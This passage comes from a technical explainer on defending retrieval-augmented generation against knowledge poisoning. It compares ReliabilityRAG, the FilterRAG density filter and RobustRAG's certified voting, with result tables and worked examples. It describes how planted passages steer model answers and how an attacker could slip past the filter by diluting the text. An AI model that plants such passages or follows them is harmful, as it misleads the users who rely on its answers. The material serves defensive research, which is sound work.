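| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
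| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The defence lowered the score by about one point when there was no attack and prevented most of the damage when there was one. Shen and colleagues also proved that the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the contradiction detector rarely errs. To meet the second condition with m genuine documents, the detector's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below 1/(2m), which is 6.25% for eight documents. The detector's error rate is about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Comparing short answers may be easier than those tests, but the theorem does not clearly cover the system as built.

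Checking every set of 50 documents would take too long, so for larger searches the system draws 20 random pairs of documents. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it, so the top document appears in about a fifth of the pairs and the bottom one in about one pair in 900. On Natural Questions, a planted document at rank 1 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.6% to 60.8%, while one at rank 50 made no difference.

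Search engines consider a site's reputation, so a high rank on the web is a reasonable sign of reliability. In a store that ranks passages by their similarity to the question, a high rank is almost a sign of unreliability. Zou and colleagues' planted passages ranked highly because they closely resembled the question, so preferring highly ranked passages would favor the attacker.

### Filtering out suspicious passages

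Another approach is to remove planted passages before the model receives them. Zou and colleagues' passages have to resemble the question and state the false answer in a short space, so they use the words of both unusually often. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this into a filter called FilterRAG. A small model first answers the question from each passage. The filter then computes

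density = (occurrences in the passage of words similar to those in the question or that answer) ÷ (number of different words in the passage)

and discards any passage at or above a threshold. In the tests, the search supplied two planted and two clean passages, and the system passed on up to two of them. The table gives GPT-4's results on MS MARCO:

| Threshold | Planted share of the text passed on | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
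|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

With no planted text in the store, accuracy was 85.1%, and 5% of answers matched the attacker's choice. With planted text and no filter, the attack succeeded 82% of the time. A threshold of 0.2 prevents nearly all of the attack's effect, but a threshold of 0.1 also discards so much genuine text that accuracy drops by more than 20 points. A second version of the filter, which adds perplexity and other measures to density, reached 84.9% accuracy with an attack success rate of 6%.

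These are good results against one type of attack by someone who doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who did know could dilute the passage with other words. Xu and colleagues conclude more generally that filters often rely on planted text looking abnormal, while newer attacks use fluent passages that fit the rest of the store.

The filter could also remove a correction. Suppose the question is "Where is the company's head office?" and the operator's entry reads "The company's head office is in Lyon". Six of the entry's seven words appear in the question or the answer, for a density of 0.86. Even if "the" and "is" don't count as matches, the density is 4/7, or 0.57, well above the threshold of 0.2. The operator, like an attacker, would have to use a longer document to get the text past the filter.

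### Answering from each passage and voting

Voting limits the influence of every passage without trying to identify the planted ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this defence as RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others. The system then combines the answers, using a simple vote for multiple-choice questions.

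Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and the system retrieves eight passages. Seven lead to the answer "Everest" and one to "Fuji". An attacker who rewrites a passage can at most take one vote from "Everest" and give it to "Fuji":

| Passages rewritten | Everest | Fuji |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each rewritten passage reduces the lead by two. The right answer is therefore certain to win against k′ rewritten passages if

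votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up > 2k′.

Here the lead is 6, which is enough to guarantee the answer if two passages are rewritten, but not if three are. This guarantee is called a certificate. It holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, because no passage can cast more than one vote.

Most attackers can add passages but can't rewrite existing ones. Each added passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the eight. The certificate then counts only the remaining genuine votes and requires a lead of more than k′. If an attacker adds three passages and the "Fuji" passage was among the top five, the remaining genuine votes are 4 to 1 for "Everest", and the three added votes again make it a 4–4 tie. If the "Fuji" passage was displaced, "Everest" wins 5 to 3.

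Open questions are harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. Xiang and colleagues tried two solutions. One extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from these keywords alone. In the standard setting with ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a single planted passage can't introduce a keyword by itself. The other builds the answer token by token, adding up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

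With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news, but only 31–38% when questions from the same dataset needed written answers and 26–36% on Natural Questions. These are worst-case figures, and actual attacks did less damage. When a planted instruction reached an undefended system, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the news questions, and its accuracy fell to 1%. With keyword voting, these figures were 12% and 64%, and with token-by-token voting they were 5% and 59%.

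Answering from each passage separately has drawbacks. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. Questions that need facts from two passages are a problem because no single answer draws on both, and Xiang and colleagues leave them to future work. Long answers also lose detail. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, keyword voting lowered GPT-4o-mini's biography score from 81.0 to 61.2 without any attack. ReliabilityRAG avoids most of that loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents, then giving the model their full text.

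The certificate also requires genuine passages with useful information to outnumber planted ones, which the attacks described earlier often prevent. If all five of Zou and colleagues' planted passages reached a set of eight, they would outvote the genuine ones by at least 5 to 3. Even without planted text, the passages that support the correct answer are often a minority of those retrieved, which limits how large a lead the correct answer can have. Voting therefore increases the number of passages an attacker needs, from one or a few to about half of those retrieved.

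*PRA-RAG* (2026) continues this approach by repeatedly sampling three of the retrieved texts and combining the samples' embeddings into one robust result. Its standard test plants one text among eight, so it too assumes that only a small minority of the retrieved texts are planted. *RAGSentinel* (2026) proposes another certified form of consensus.

### The vote also defeats a genuine correction

Now suppose the company has moved from Paris to Lyon. Seven older passages still give the answer "Paris", and the operator adds one correct note with the answer "Lyon". "Paris" wins 7 to 1. The certificate now protects the wrong answer, because it guarantees that the answer would stay "Paris" even if two more correct notes replaced old passages. The rule that one passage may not change the answer applies to the operator's passage as much as to an attacker's.

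Ranking doesn't solve this, because ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to choose between sets of equal size. It would choose the seven consistent old documents over the new one even if the search ranked the new one first. The problem is worst just after a fact has changed, when most of the text about it is out of date and a correction is most useful.

An operator who controls the store can edit the old passages. Correcting four of them gives "Lyon" a majority of 5 to 3. Lewis and colleagues got a similar effect by replacing all of Wikipedia. But finding every old statement of a fact takes work, and a search assistant's operator can't edit other people's websites.

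The operator could instead mark certain entries as authoritative and let them bypass the vote. A single correction would then be enough again, provided the model follows it. The system would have to set the mark from a verified record of who wrote the entry, because an attacker can copy a label inside the text. Anyone who gained permission to write marked entries would also need only one entry to change the model's answer.
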